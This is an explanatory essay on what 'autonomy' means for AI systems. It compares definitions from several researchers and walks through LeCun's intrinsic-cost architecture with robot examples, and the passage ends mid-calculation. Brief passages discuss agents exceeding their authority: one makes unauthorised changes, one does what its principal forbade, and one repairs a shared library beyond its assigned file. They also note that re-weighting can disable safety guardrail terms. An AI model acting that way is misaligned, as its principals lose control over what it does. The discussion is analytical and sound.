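# Autonomy in AI: built-in objectives, external supervision and reward, and what the word means

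## What does it mean to call an AI system autonomous?

In artificial intelligence, "autonomous" usually describes a system that works without human intervention, such as a driverless car. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) describe a car at Level 5, the highest grade of driving automation, as reliable in any environment and needing no human attention, so it has no steering wheel or pedals. The passenger still picks the destination, though, and some researchers reserve the word for systems whose goals come from within them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022) calls for machines whose behaviour comes from "intrinsic objectives" rather than fixed programs, human supervision or external rewards. This use is closer to the word's Greek roots, *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law).

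### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. On a broad reading, this includes a thermostat. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it perceives into actions. A policy can be as simple as "If the floor ahead is dirty, drive forward and brush", but a modern robot's policy is more likely to be a large neural network. An objective is the quantity or condition that ranks the things the agent could do and so selects its behaviour, either in training or while the agent runs. An engineer can write a policy by hand without writing down an objective.

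Most policies are now learned. In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answer, such as "clean" or "dirty" for photographs of floors, and the training procedure adjusts the system until its answers match the labels.

Self-supervised learning doesn't need labels. The training procedure hides part of an image, a video or a text, and the system learns to predict the hidden part from the visible part. A system that has learned to predict enough video may develop a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. As Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, people still have to obtain the data and design the scheme that splits each sample into an input and a target, and both jobs typically take considerable expertise.

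Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward signal), and adjusts its policy so as to collect more. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, separates this from supervised learning by contrasting a critic with a teacher: a teacher tells the learner what it should have done, while a critic only scores what it did. What counts is the total over the future, so the agent may have to give up points now for more points later. In the notation of Dupoux and colleagues, the learner looks for the policy π that maximises

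J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward for that state and action, and E is the average over the possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a point ten steps from now is worth about a third of a point now.

The formula doesn't specify where the reward signal r comes from. A person might press a button, a video game might report its score, or the machine might compute r from its own sensors. Barto regards this as a strength of the theory because engineers can apply it to many different kinds of machine.

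The methods also differ in how much information a learner gets from each example. Dawid and LeCun roughly estimate millions of bits per sample in self-supervised learning, between 10 and 10,000 in supervised learning, and a few bits for some of the samples in reinforcement learning. This is why reinforcement learning does well at games, which a program can play repeatedly in parallel, and struggles where each attempt takes real time and a bad one can destroy the machine.

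### Four versions of one cleaning robot

LeCun's contrast names four sources of behaviour, and a household robot that cleans floors could have any of them.

The rule robot follows a program written by its engineer. It drives in straight lines, turns at walls, brushes wherever the dirt sensor fires, and returns to the dock at 15 per cent charge. It doesn't learn. It works well in the kind of flat the engineer had in mind, but if nobody thought of spilt milk, it will brush the milk across the kitchen.

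The copying robot learned from a human cleaner. Cameras recorded her for some weeks, and supervised training adjusted the policy until the robot's movements matched hers. If she never moved the sofa, the robot won't either. LeCun distinguishes this direct copying from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine watches an expert, infers the expert's objective, and pursues it by its own means. Such a robot might infer that the cleaner wanted a dirt-free floor, and move the sofa.

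The robot that learned from points had a trainer who watched it work, gave it ten points for a clean room and took off five for a broken vase. When training ended, the trainer left and the robot stopped receiving points, but it kept the policy it had learned.

The cost robot carries a formula and tries to keep its value low:

cost = dirt + 2 × battery used − 0.5 × novelty

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Dirt is the share of the floor that is dirty, battery used is the share of the charge that has gone, and novelty measures how unfamiliar the robot's surroundings are. With a world model, the robot predicts where each course of action would lead and takes the one with the lowest cost. If its battery is nearly flat and it carries on in the kitchen, it predicts dirt of 0.2 and battery use of 0.9, for a cost of 2.0. If it goes to the dock, dirt stays at 0.6 but battery use falls to 0.1, for a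 cost of 0.8, so it docks even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. With a fresh battery, it might choose between finishing the kitchen (dirt 0.2, battery 0.3, novelty 0, cost 0.8) and exploring a room it has never entered (dirt 0.6, battery 0.3, novelty 1, cost 0.7). It explores the new room, but without the novelty term it would have finished the kitchen.

LeCun's proposal also adds up weighted terms of this kind, and he gives two reasons for preferring an objective to a fixed program. The engineer has to design only the objective, not the whole behaviour, and an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. Both reasons seem right as far as they go, but choosing the formula is now the difficult part. If the engineer raises the weight on novelty from 0.5 to 2, the robot will visit every unvisited room before it deals with the kitchen. Dupoux and colleagues list the same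 problem among the limits of learning by action, which depends on well-specified reward functions that natural settings rarely provide.

The points robot and the cost robot differ less than they appear to. In Barto's account, the "agent" in reinforcement learning is only the part of the robot that learns from reward. Everything else belongs to that part's environment, including any circuit inside the same casing that computes the reward. (In an animal, the critic that computes the reward is part of the nervous system.) The learning component receives the same sort of input whether a number comes from a trainer's remote control or from the battery gauge. Suppose that the trainer always followed a written scoring sheet. An engineer could program the sheet into the robot, add the sensors needed to apply it, and send the trainer home before training began. The scores and the resulting policy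 would be the same, but the reward would now be internal instead of external. Whether a reward counts as "external" therefore depends on where we draw the boundary around the system, which is usually at the casing.

### Who intervenes, where the goals come from, and who can stop it

People who ask whether the robot is autonomous may be asking any of three things. They may want to know who intervenes while it works, which is a question about its operational independence. They may want to know its goal origin: whether its goals come from an instruction, a designer, training, or the system's own choice. Or they may be asking about retained authority, the standing power of a person or organisation to redirect, limit or stop the machine. How an engineer made the robot bears mainly on goal origin. The other two depend largely on the arrangements around it, and these can vary freely:

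| Robot and arrangement | Who intervenes while it works | Where its goals come from | Who can redirect or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule robot, alone in a locked warehouse overnight | Nobody | The engineer's program | Nobody until morning |
| Copying robot that waits for approval before each room | The owner, every few minutes | The human cleaner's example | The owner |
| Points robot with a stop button in a phone app | Nobody, on a normal day | The trainer's scoring | The owner, at any moment |
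| Cost robot with a power switch and a sealed formula | Nobody, on a normal day | A formula that the robot computes and a designer chose | The owner can stop it but cannot rewrite the formula |

The rule robot is the crudest machine in the table, but nobody intervenes in its work or can stop it during the night. If the cost robot's owner insisted on approving each room, the cost robot would have less operational independence than the rule robot, even though it is the only one that computes its own objective.

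How often a person intervenes is also separate from how much authority she has. An owner may have full authority over a robot and never use the stop button, while a helpdesk worker might answer the robot's queries all day without being able to switch it off. A person may also be able to stop a machine but have little power to redirect it, as with the sealed formula. LeCun wants the intrinsic part of the cost closed to learning and to "external modifications", so that the machine's behaviour does not collapse or drift. Another module in his design may re-weight the terms from task to task, which leaves some room for redirection, but the terms themselves stay fixed.

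The words "while it works" matter too, because people had spent weeks on the copying robot and the points robot before either cleaned a room alone. Dupoux and colleagues complain that current AI models in general learn essentially nothing once deployed, and that human experts have to rebuild them with new data when conditions change. In their word, learning is "outsourced". A system could run for a year without help and still not be autonomous as a learner, which is the kind of autonomy they care about.

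### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Goal origin is the hardest of the three to discuss clearly, partly because researchers use "intrinsic" in two ways. LeCun calls an objective intrinsic when the system computes it. His intrinsic cost for a robot includes counterparts of pain and hunger, such as excessive force on the body and low energy reserves, and may also include curiosity and a liking for human company. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. By LeCun's standard, all three terms in the cleaning robot's formula are intrinsic.

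Much of the research on intrinsic motivation would count only the novelty term as intrinsic. As Oudeyer and Kaplan write in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, "Intrinsic is not a synonym of internal." In their example, a child who does his homework to escape punishment by his parents has an external motive, which is also extrinsic because he does the work for the sake of something else. If he does it because he hopes for a certain job as an adult, the motive is internal, since he generated it himself, but still extrinsic. His motive is both internal and intrinsic only if he does the homework for fun.

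The distinction comes from psychology. An influential mid-twentieth-century theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, or to things that an animal had learned to associate with them. The experiments that Barto reviews did not fit this theory. Under certain conditions, hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Psychologists wanted a name for whatever drove this behaviour, and they wanted it to exclude hunger, even though hunger also arises inside the body. Daniel Berlyne, whose theory Oudeyer and Kaplan adopt, therefore classed hunger and thirst as sources of extrinsic motivation.

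Oudeyer and Kaplan derive from Berlyne's work a test that an engineer can apply. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends mainly on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever the information is about. Surprise passes because a robot can measure how far a reading departs from its prediction without any record of whether the reading came from a camera, a microphone or the battery gauge. "The battery is low" fails because someone must first specify that this channel measures energy and that a low level is bad. The dirt term fails for the same reason. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the search for food or water as an example of a motivation that is not intrinsic.

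Not everyone draws the line there, and Barto calls a formal distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation "elusive". But using the terms interchangeably can mislead readers. Someone familiar with research on curiosity may take LeCun's "intrinsic objectives" to mean that a machine explores for the sake of exploring, but a robot that only protected its battery would also fit his description. It is safer to call anything the system computes from its own state a "built-in objective" and keep "intrinsic motivation" for drives such as curiosity.

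### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the word

Suppose two people inspect the cost robot after it has cleaned an office for a month. They agree that nobody intervened, that the robot computed its own cost at every step, that a designer chose the three terms and their weights, and that the caretaker could have cut the power on any evening. One calls the robot autonomous because it did the job alone, and the other disagrees because somebody else decided what it should count as a cost. Inspecting the robot further would not settle this, since they already agree about how it works. A third person could add a condition, such as the one Barto takes from the researchers McFarland and Bösser, that changes in behaviour must result from explicit decisions between alternatives. The cost robot would meet this condition and the rule robot would not, even if both had cleaned the same office equally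 well.

This disagreement about a word can have consequences. If the building's safety rules required a remote stop on every "autonomous" cleaning machine, the first inspector would order one for this robot and the second would not.

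## How do researchers define autonomy, and where do they disagree?

In 1995 and 1996, several groups of computer scientists tried to settle what makes a program an "agent" and what makes an agent autonomous. Companies and laboratories were calling all sorts of software "agents", and Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, warned that the word might become a "noise" term. The groups did not agree, and later researchers have added more definitions. Some of these definitions depend on whether anyone intervenes, others on goals or learning, and one from 2026 only on authority.

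### Working without intervention

Wooldridge and Jennings define an autonomous agent as one that works "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and has at least some control over its actions and internal state. The words "or others" exclude a robot that another program steers from minute to minute, even if no human is involved. They list taking the initiative as a separate property of agents, called "pro-activeness", so a program could be autonomous in their sense and still do nothing until somebody gave it work. Their definition also doesn't depend on who chose the agent's goals.

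This definition is useful to anyone who wants to know how much supervision a machine needs, but Wooldridge and Jennings don't say how much control is enough. A thermostat runs for months untouched, and a circuit inside it determines when the boiler comes on. If that counts as control over its actions, almost any machine that runs unattended is autonomous. The meaning of "direct" is also unclear, because the engineer who wrote the rule robot's program affected every move it made, but did so in advance.

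### Automated or autonomous

Engineers often avoid this result by calling such machines "automated" instead. Roughly, an automated machine carries out a fixed procedure, while an autonomous one can work out what to do when the procedure no longer fits. This distinction requires a stronger definition of autonomy than freedom from intervention, since a fixed procedure can run for years without help.

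Russell and Norvig (1995), in the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". They imagine a clock whose manufacturer knows that the owner will travel to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time, but Russell and Norvig would credit the intelligence to the designer. In a footnote, they acknowledge a weaker use of the word, for machines that nobody is directly steering at the time, and explain that their own definition asks for more.

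Russell and Norvig's reason is mainly practical. A machine that relies on built-in assumptions works only while those assumptions hold. They give the example of a dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If somebody takes the ball away as the beetle is carrying it back, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the same plugging movements without it. But a machine with no initial knowledge would have to act at random, so they would give it some, much as evolution gives animals reflexes.

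Russell and Norvig place a chess program at the far end of their scale. It consists of a table with a reply to every possible sequence of moves, which would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. The program could play perfectly, but they say it would have no autonomy because its designer had worked out every move beforehand.

The example also shows a problem with the word "experience". The program responds to what it perceives, since it looks up the moves played so far, but it doesn't learn. The wording in a set of online study notes on the textbook, also called *Intelligent Agents*, is clearer: an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge "rather than on its own percepts and learning processes".

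Large language models pose a harder problem for Russell and Norvig's definition, which long predates them. Such a model learns from text that other people wrote and its developers selected, and it may learn little more once people start to use it. The definition doesn't settle whether this text counts as the model's own experience or its designers' prior knowledge. The model is highly autonomous if the text counts as experience, since its developers wrote little of its behaviour by hand, but it resembles the Australian clock if the text counts as prior knowledge. This choice determines how the definition applies to most current AI systems.

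Roboticists who study "autonomous mental development" take the emphasis on learning further. They want the designer to write a general learning program without knowing which tasks the robot will face. This rules out a machine that learned only to play chess, however well it learned. It also makes autonomy depend partly on what the designer had in mind. If two robots were identical and had identical histories, one could still count as autonomous and the other not, because only the second robot's engineer had a task in mind.

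According to Wheeler's *Autonomy*, the philosopher Margaret Boden thinks autonomy depends on three things. The first is learning, or how far a system's past has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, so that two machines built alike may come to respond differently to the same event. The second is how far those mechanisms arise from the system itself rather than from an outside design. In a well-known simulation of flocking birds, for example, each virtual bird follows three local rules, roughly to keep some distance from its neighbours, stay near them and match their speed. The flock holds together as it steers around obstacles, although no program directs it as a whole. Boden's third factor is how far the system can examine its own mechanisms and change them.

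Boden thinks of autonomy as a matter of degree along each of these lines, and Russell and Norvig's "to the extent that" also allows for degrees. Wheeler finds her account useful but incomplete. A machine could do well on all three counts, he argues, without being able to arrive at a life plan of its own and revise it in the light of evidence, which is close to what the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig means by full autonomy. (Wheeler also mentions a biological tradition in which an autonomous system is one that produces and maintains its own boundary.)

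### Whose agenda?

Other researchers focus on goals. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. The system need not have chosen this agenda, though the phrase quoted by itself can suggest that it did. In Franklin and Graesser's account, humans and animals satisfy drives that evolved, while software agents can be "pursuing goals designed in by some other agent", so "its own agenda" seems to mean little more than the agenda the system acts on.

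The other conditions are mainly what separate agents from ordinary programs. A payroll program fails them because its output doesn't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors and corrects text as a person types might pass.

A thermostat and a bacterium both pass all the tests, which Franklin and Graesser readily accept. They wanted to define the broadest class of agents and expected others to add conditions for particular purposes. They concede that the class is probably too large to be useful without them. That seems right, because we can learn from a definition that covers both a thermostat and a schoolteacher what the two have in common, but not why anyone would worry about giving one of them more freedom.

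Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, do require goals that come from within. They wrote their definitions in Z, a formal language for specifying software, and arranged everything in nested classes:

Object = a set of attributes + a set of possible actions

Agent = object + goals, where the set of goals is not empty

Autonomous agent = agent + motivations, where the set of motivations is not empty

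For Luck and d'Inverno, an object becomes an agent when it serves somebody's purpose. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, and it goes back to being an object when nobody is using it. They imagine a waiter looking at a half-full cup of tea. If he thinks the customer still wants the tea, he sees the cup as the customer's agent and leaves it on the table.

The cup gets its goal from the customer. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must start it. These are the autonomous agents, whose goals are "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". Their goals come from motivations, which Luck and d'Inverno define as desires or preferences that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals. Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. For example, greed is a motivation that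 may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno's example of a potentially autonomous machine is a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of attaching tyres to cars. When its power runs low, it may switch to recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it can decide to pause. They call this robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its surroundings and nobody imposes them.

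Luck and d'Inverno define the robot's "achievement" motivation as fixing tyres onto cars on a production line, which is presumably the job it was bought to do. They define "hunger" as maintaining power levels, which looks more like a goal because a power level is a describable state of affairs. If the engineer relabelled both motivations as goals and called recharging a subgoal, the robot would behave exactly as before but would no longer count as autonomous. The Z notation specifies precisely what follows from having a motivation, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a given machine has one. Luck and d'Inverno also leave open how motivations produce goals, and they don't ask whether a motivation that an engineer installed belongs to the robot.

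Luck and d'Inverno also disagree with Boden about whether autonomy comes in degrees. They call it an absolute concept: "It either exists or it does not." This is hard to reconcile with their claim near the end that software assistants' autonomy depends on whether they can function independently of their users and modify their goals as circumstances change. Both abilities seem to come in degrees, and the first is close to Wooldridge and Jennings's freedom from intervention.

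### Control and authority

In *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) split autonomy into two properties. Self-sufficiency is a system's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A toddler is fairly self-directed but has very little self-sufficiency. A cleaning robot that can recharge itself, free itself from a rug and replace its own brushes is fairly self-sufficient, but it has very little self-directedness if it goes only where its owner sends it.

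The distinction explains how two sensible people can disagree about the same machine. It is less helpful for deciding whether the machine is autonomous, because it doesn't set a threshold on either dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues probably wouldn't see this as a defect. They consider "autonomous systems" a mistaken label, and the seven myths they list include the idea that achieving full autonomy removes the need for human collaboration.

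"Freedom from outside control" can also mean either that people rarely intervene or that nobody is entitled to. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, defines autonomy solely by that entitlement. An agent is autonomous when nobody holds an operative "mandate" over it, and "delegated" otherwise. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf, which that person (the "principal") created and can revoke. Ferreira writes the mandate at time t as Jₜ, so an autonomous agent has Jₜ = ∅.

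"Autonomous goals can have any origin", Ferreira writes, including the agent itself, its training or a person who handed them over and kept no authority. Ownership also doesn't determine whether an agent is autonomous. A software company might run an agent for a customer who holds the mandate. The customer can end the agent's right to act for her by withdrawing the mandate, and the company can end the agent's operation by shutting it down. Only the customer's power makes the agent delegated. An agent with no mandate would still be autonomous even if its owner could switch it off. Ferreira nevertheless wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can do so.

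Ferreira classes a self-driving car as delegated if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well the car drives by itself. This classification is reasonable if the concern is who is accountable for the car's behaviour, but it differs greatly from what most people mean by an autonomous car.

A greater difficulty is that a mandate grants authority, which can differ from power. Suppose that a delegated agent does something its principal has forbidden. Many people would say that it had become autonomous in a worrying way. For Ferreira, it has exceeded its authority but remains a delegated agent as long as the mandate is in force. And if the customer revokes the mandate but the company leaves the agent running with the same goals, Ferreira's definition seems to make the agent autonomous at that moment, although nothing inside it has changed. The definition is good at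 identifying who is answerable, but it doesn't measure how well anyone controls the machine.

### Agency and capability

Researchers also disagree about how autonomy relates to agency. Franklin and Graesser hardly separate the two, since they define every agent as having control over its own actions. Luck and d'Inverno require very little for agency and much more for autonomy. They count even a rock as an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs.

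Ferreira places most of the requirements on agency itself. An agent must have standing commitments, perceive its situation, assess what matters in it, choose within constraints, and revise what it does in response to feedback. Ferreira asks whether a system is autonomous or delegated only if it meets this minimum. Systems can meet these conditions to different degrees, but Ferreira treats the distinction between autonomous and delegated as binary.

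Capability, or how well a system can do things, is distinct from both. The perfect chess table would be highly capable but have no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, while Franklin and Graesser's bacterium shows that a system can be autonomous with little capability. The two are easy to confuse because a more capable machine usually needs less help. When a coding agent gets better at fixing its own errors, the programmer interrupts it less often, and its operational independence grows. But its goals may still come from the same source, and the programmer has as much authority over it as before. Ferreira adds that a capable agent can fail its principal by doing more than the task called for, such as making unauthorised changes.

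### Four test cases

The following table applies the definitions to four machines. The thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its owner set. The chess program learned by playing against itself, and it plays whole games. The coding agent works overnight on an assigned task, reading test results and changing its approach while the programmer sleeps. The curious robot has no assigned task, but its designer gave it a reward for novelty, so it wanders around a building and goes wherever its sensors find something new.

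Some of the verdicts come from the researchers. Franklin and Graesser discuss the thermostat, and Ferreira discusses the thermostat, a game-playing agent that learned by self-play, and a coding agent. The other verdicts come from applying the wording of the published definitions to each case.

| What makes a system autonomous | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent | Curious robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
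| No direct intervention (Wooldridge and Jennings) | Yes, if its circuit counts as control | Yes | Yes, unless it has to wake the programmer | Yes |
| Its own agenda, pursued over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Yes | Yes, while it plays | Yes | Yes |
| Goals generated from motivations (Luck and d'Inverno) | No | No | No, unless it can modify its goals | Yes |
| Its own experience (Russell and Norvig) | No | To a large extent | Depends on whether training counts | To a large extent |
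| Development not tied to a task | No | No | No, if its developers trained it for coding | Yes, if it can go on to learn new tasks |
| Self-sufficiency and self-directedness (Bradshaw and colleagues) | Self-sufficient in one small job, not self-directed | Self-sufficient at the board, free to choose moves but not its aim | Self-sufficient overnight, directed by its task | Self-directed, self-sufficient only if it can recharge |
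| No mandate (Ferreira) | Not an agent | Yes | No | Yes, if it meets the minimum for an agent |

A thermostat clearly qualifies as an autonomous agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because it senses the room, acts on it continuously, and changes the temperature that it will sense next. Ferreira objects that it is not an agent because its threshold is fixed and its response is wired in, so it doesn't assess anything. Ferreira does find a small mandate in the temperature setting, since the owner gives the device its job and can change or cancel it, and therefore calls the thermostat a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. Russell and Norvig's treatment of the chess table implies that a thermostat is not autonomous, since it is in effect a lookup table with two entries, one for "too cold" and one for "warm enough".

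Ferreira disagrees with Luck and d'Inverno about whether the chess program is autonomous. A programmer chose winning as its goal, and Luck and d'Inverno say that programs of this kind lack motivations that generate goals. One could call the wish to win a motivation and the capture of a bishop a goal, but this raises the same problem as the tyre robot. Ferreira calls the program autonomous, whoever chose its goal, because nobody has a mandate over its play. If a chess club entered it in a tournament to play on the club's behalf, and could withdraw it, Ferreira's definition would make it a delegated agent, even if it played exactly the same moves.

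For the coding agent, the difference is largely between supervision and authority. Nobody intervenes during the night, which satisfies Wooldridge and Jennings's definition, but the developer assigned the task and can revoke it, so Ferreira calls the agent delegated. On Luck and d'Inverno's account, whether the agent is autonomous may depend on what it does overnight. Suppose it finds that the fault lies in a shared library and repairs that instead of the file it was given. This could be a new subgoal within the assigned task, or it could be a modified goal, which would count towards autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno don't specify where one becomes the other.

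The curious robot comes closest to meeting every definition, though for different reasons. Luck and d'Inverno would have to accept it if they accept the tyre robot, since its curiosity generates goals such as entering an unfamiliar room. Russell and Norvig would look at how its past affects its behaviour. Which rooms count as unfamiliar depends on where it has already been, though the designer decided that novelty should matter. Ferreira would ask whether someone had sent it to do a job. The robot could be autonomous if a museum let it loose in its basement with no task, but it would be a delegated agent if the museum had asked for a map and could cancel the request, even if it was just as curious and visited the same rooms in the same order.

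## What is LeCun's proposal for autonomous machine intelligence?

Luck and d'Inverno required an autonomous agent to generate goals from its own motivations, but they did not specify how a machine would do this. LeCun describes one way in a position paper on machines driven by intrinsic objectives, published on the peer-review website OpenReview on 27 June 2022. The paper combines existing ideas into one design and reports no experiments. LeCun says that other researchers had already proposed almost all of the ideas.

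LeCun starts from how little practice people need. An adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement-learning trials to learn that it will skid if it takes a bend too fast. He thinks the adolescent learns faster because she already has a world model. She knows enough about how heavy objects move to predict the skid without experiencing it. A machine with a good world model could also predict the results of dangerous actions instead of trying them on the road. But a world model only predicts outcomes, so the machine also needs a way to rank them. In LeCun's proposal, the intrinsic objectives do this.

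### Six modules

The design has six modules. The right-hand column shows what each might do in a robot that delivers parcels around an office.

| Module | What it does | In the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors | Locates the parcel, the walls and the people nearby |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts how the state will change | Predicts that the corridor will be crowded at nine o'clock |
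| Cost | Converts a state into a single number, where lower is better | Gives a high number to a nearly flat battery |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, current and predicted states with their costs | Records how far the battery fell on the last trip |
| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions and sends commands to the motors | Compares the lift with the ramp |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task in hand | Tunes perception to read door numbers |

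LeCun calls the cost "energy" and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort. He supposes that the agent has only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. What a robot learns about doors while delivering parcels would then also help it fetch somebody. But with only one model, the agent can plan only one complex task at a time.

He also assumes that every module is differentiable, which roughly means that the machine can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output. It can therefore work backwards from a high predicted cost, through the world model, to find changes in its actions that would reduce the cost.

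### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-1, perception estimates the state s[0] and a policy produces an action directly:

a[0] = A(s[0])

This is a reaction, such as swerving around a chair. The agent doesn't use the world model or the cost to choose it.

Mode-2 uses both:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0].
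2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores: F = Σₜ C(s[t]).
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower F, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring until it finds a cheap plan.
6. The actor carries out only the first action, or the first few, and the agent then plans again from what it now perceives.
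7. The memory stores the states and their costs.

Engineers have used this procedure, called "model-predictive control", for decades. Replanning after every step or two limits the damage from a poor prediction, because the agent soon sees where it has ended up. In LeCun's proposal, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost function, whereas in classical control an engineer writes both.

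Mode-2 takes a lot of computation, so the agent also uses its plans to train the policy A. It plans a sequence of actions, then adjusts A until A's output for each state is close to the planned action. This is supervised learning in which the agent's own planner supplies the targets. The parcel robot might plan its way through a revolving door the first few times and later go through without planning.

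### How the cost module ranks plans

LeCun divides the cost into an intrinsic cost, IC, and a trainable cost, TC, which he also calls the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is a drive that the designer builds in, such as avoiding a flat battery. Each TCⱼ is a term that the agent learns. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, which determine how much each term counts.

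Suppose that somebody asks the parcel robot to take a package upstairs when its battery is low. The battery and collision terms belong to the intrinsic cost, and the task term, which measures how late the package will be, belongs to the critic. The actor proposes two plans. In plan A the robot delivers the package first, and in plan B it recharges first. The world model predicts what each would lead to, and the cost module adds up the terms:

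| Plan | Battery | Collision | Task | Total with equal weights | Total with a task weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deliver first | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B: recharge first | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

With equal weights, plan B has the lower total, 5 against 7, so the robot chooses it and the package waits. If the configurator raises the task weight to 3, the lateness in plan B adds 9 to its total instead of 3, and the robot chooses plan A, with 7 against 11. The robot switches plans when the task weight passes 5/3, although its drives, its world model and the two plans stay the same.

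An assigned task enters this design through the configurator. LeCun describes the configurator as taking input from all the other modules and doesn't mention a separate channel for instructions, so a spoken request would presumably reach it through perception. A machine with an intrinsic objective can still take orders. The robot delivers the package because a person asked, even though it computes every term in its objective itself. The request becomes one of several terms, and the need to keep the battery charged can outweigh it.

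### How the critic learns

The intrinsic cost measures only the agent's current state. If a robot is at the far end of a building with half its charge left, its battery cost may be low even though it won't have enough power to get back. Predicting every step of the next half hour with the world model would be slow, so the critic learns to estimate future intrinsic costs directly from the current state.

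As the agent plans, the intrinsic cost module stores sets of three items in memory: the time τ, the state s at that time, and its intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from a later time, τ + δ. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

‖ IC(s at τ + δ) − TC(s at τ) ‖²

For example, the memory might record the robot at the far end of the building at minute 10 and an intrinsic cost of 6 at minute 40. If the critic's estimate at minute 10 was 2, the squared error is 16, and training will move the estimate towards 6. The critic will later predict a higher cost for plans that take the robot to that end of the building, before its battery has run down. Nobody has to label data or give rewards. LeCun says this resembles how some reinforcement-learning methods train their critics.

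But the formula covers only part of what LeCun wants the critic to do. The configurator also uses the critic to set subgoals, such as getting a nut onto a screw, and LeCun suggests training a network to measure how far the world is from such a condition. A loose nut doesn't hurt the robot or drain its battery, so a critic trained only to predict those costs wouldn't learn to register it. LeCun also says that an agent could get a critic term through inverse reinforcement learning. If the parcel robot learned its task term this way, by watching couriers, people would be supplying part of its objective.

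### Fixed drives with adjustable weights

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be "immutable", but the configurator can change the weights uᵢ. In the parcel robot, a fixed rule converts the battery reading into a number, but the configurator can change how much that number counts.

Suppose the configurator leaves the task weight at 1 and lowers the battery weight, u. Plan A's cost is now 6u + 1 and plan B's is u + 4, so the robot delivers first whenever u is below 0.6. If u is 0, the robot plans as if its battery didn't matter, although the drive itself is intact.

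A designer couldn't solve this just by holding the intrinsic weights constant. The choice of plan depends only on the ratios between the weights, so tripling the task weight has the same effect as cutting both intrinsic weights to a third. To protect the battery drive, the designer would also have to cap the task weight or impose a limit that no weight could override.

LeCun warns that complex changes to the intrinsic cost could make an agent's basic drives hard to control, including "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He would therefore allow only simple re-weighting of the intrinsic cost and keep more flexible adjustments for the critic. But simple re-weighting is enough to switch off the battery drive in the example, and he doesn't propose limits on the weights.

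LeCun calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. It is meant to break a complex task into subgoals and set up the agent for each one in turn, but he doesn't specify how it would do this or learn to do it. This is a serious gap in a theory of autonomy, because the configurator determines whether a drive or a task takes priority at any given moment.

### Why reward is not enough

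LeCun contrasts his design with reinforcement learning, in which the environment usually supplies the reward and the agent doesn't know the function behind it. The agent has to act to find out what reward it gets. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is a differentiable function inside the agent, and the agent can apply it to states that haven't happened.

Suppose that a robot must choose how fast to push a box. Its world model predicts that a push at speed a will send the box s = 3a metres, and its cost is (s − 6)², which is lowest when the box stops at 6 metres. At a speed of 1, the box would stop at 3 metres, for a cost of 9. The robot can calculate what a slightly faster push would do:

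dC/da = dC/ds × ds/da = 2(3 − 6) × 3 = −18

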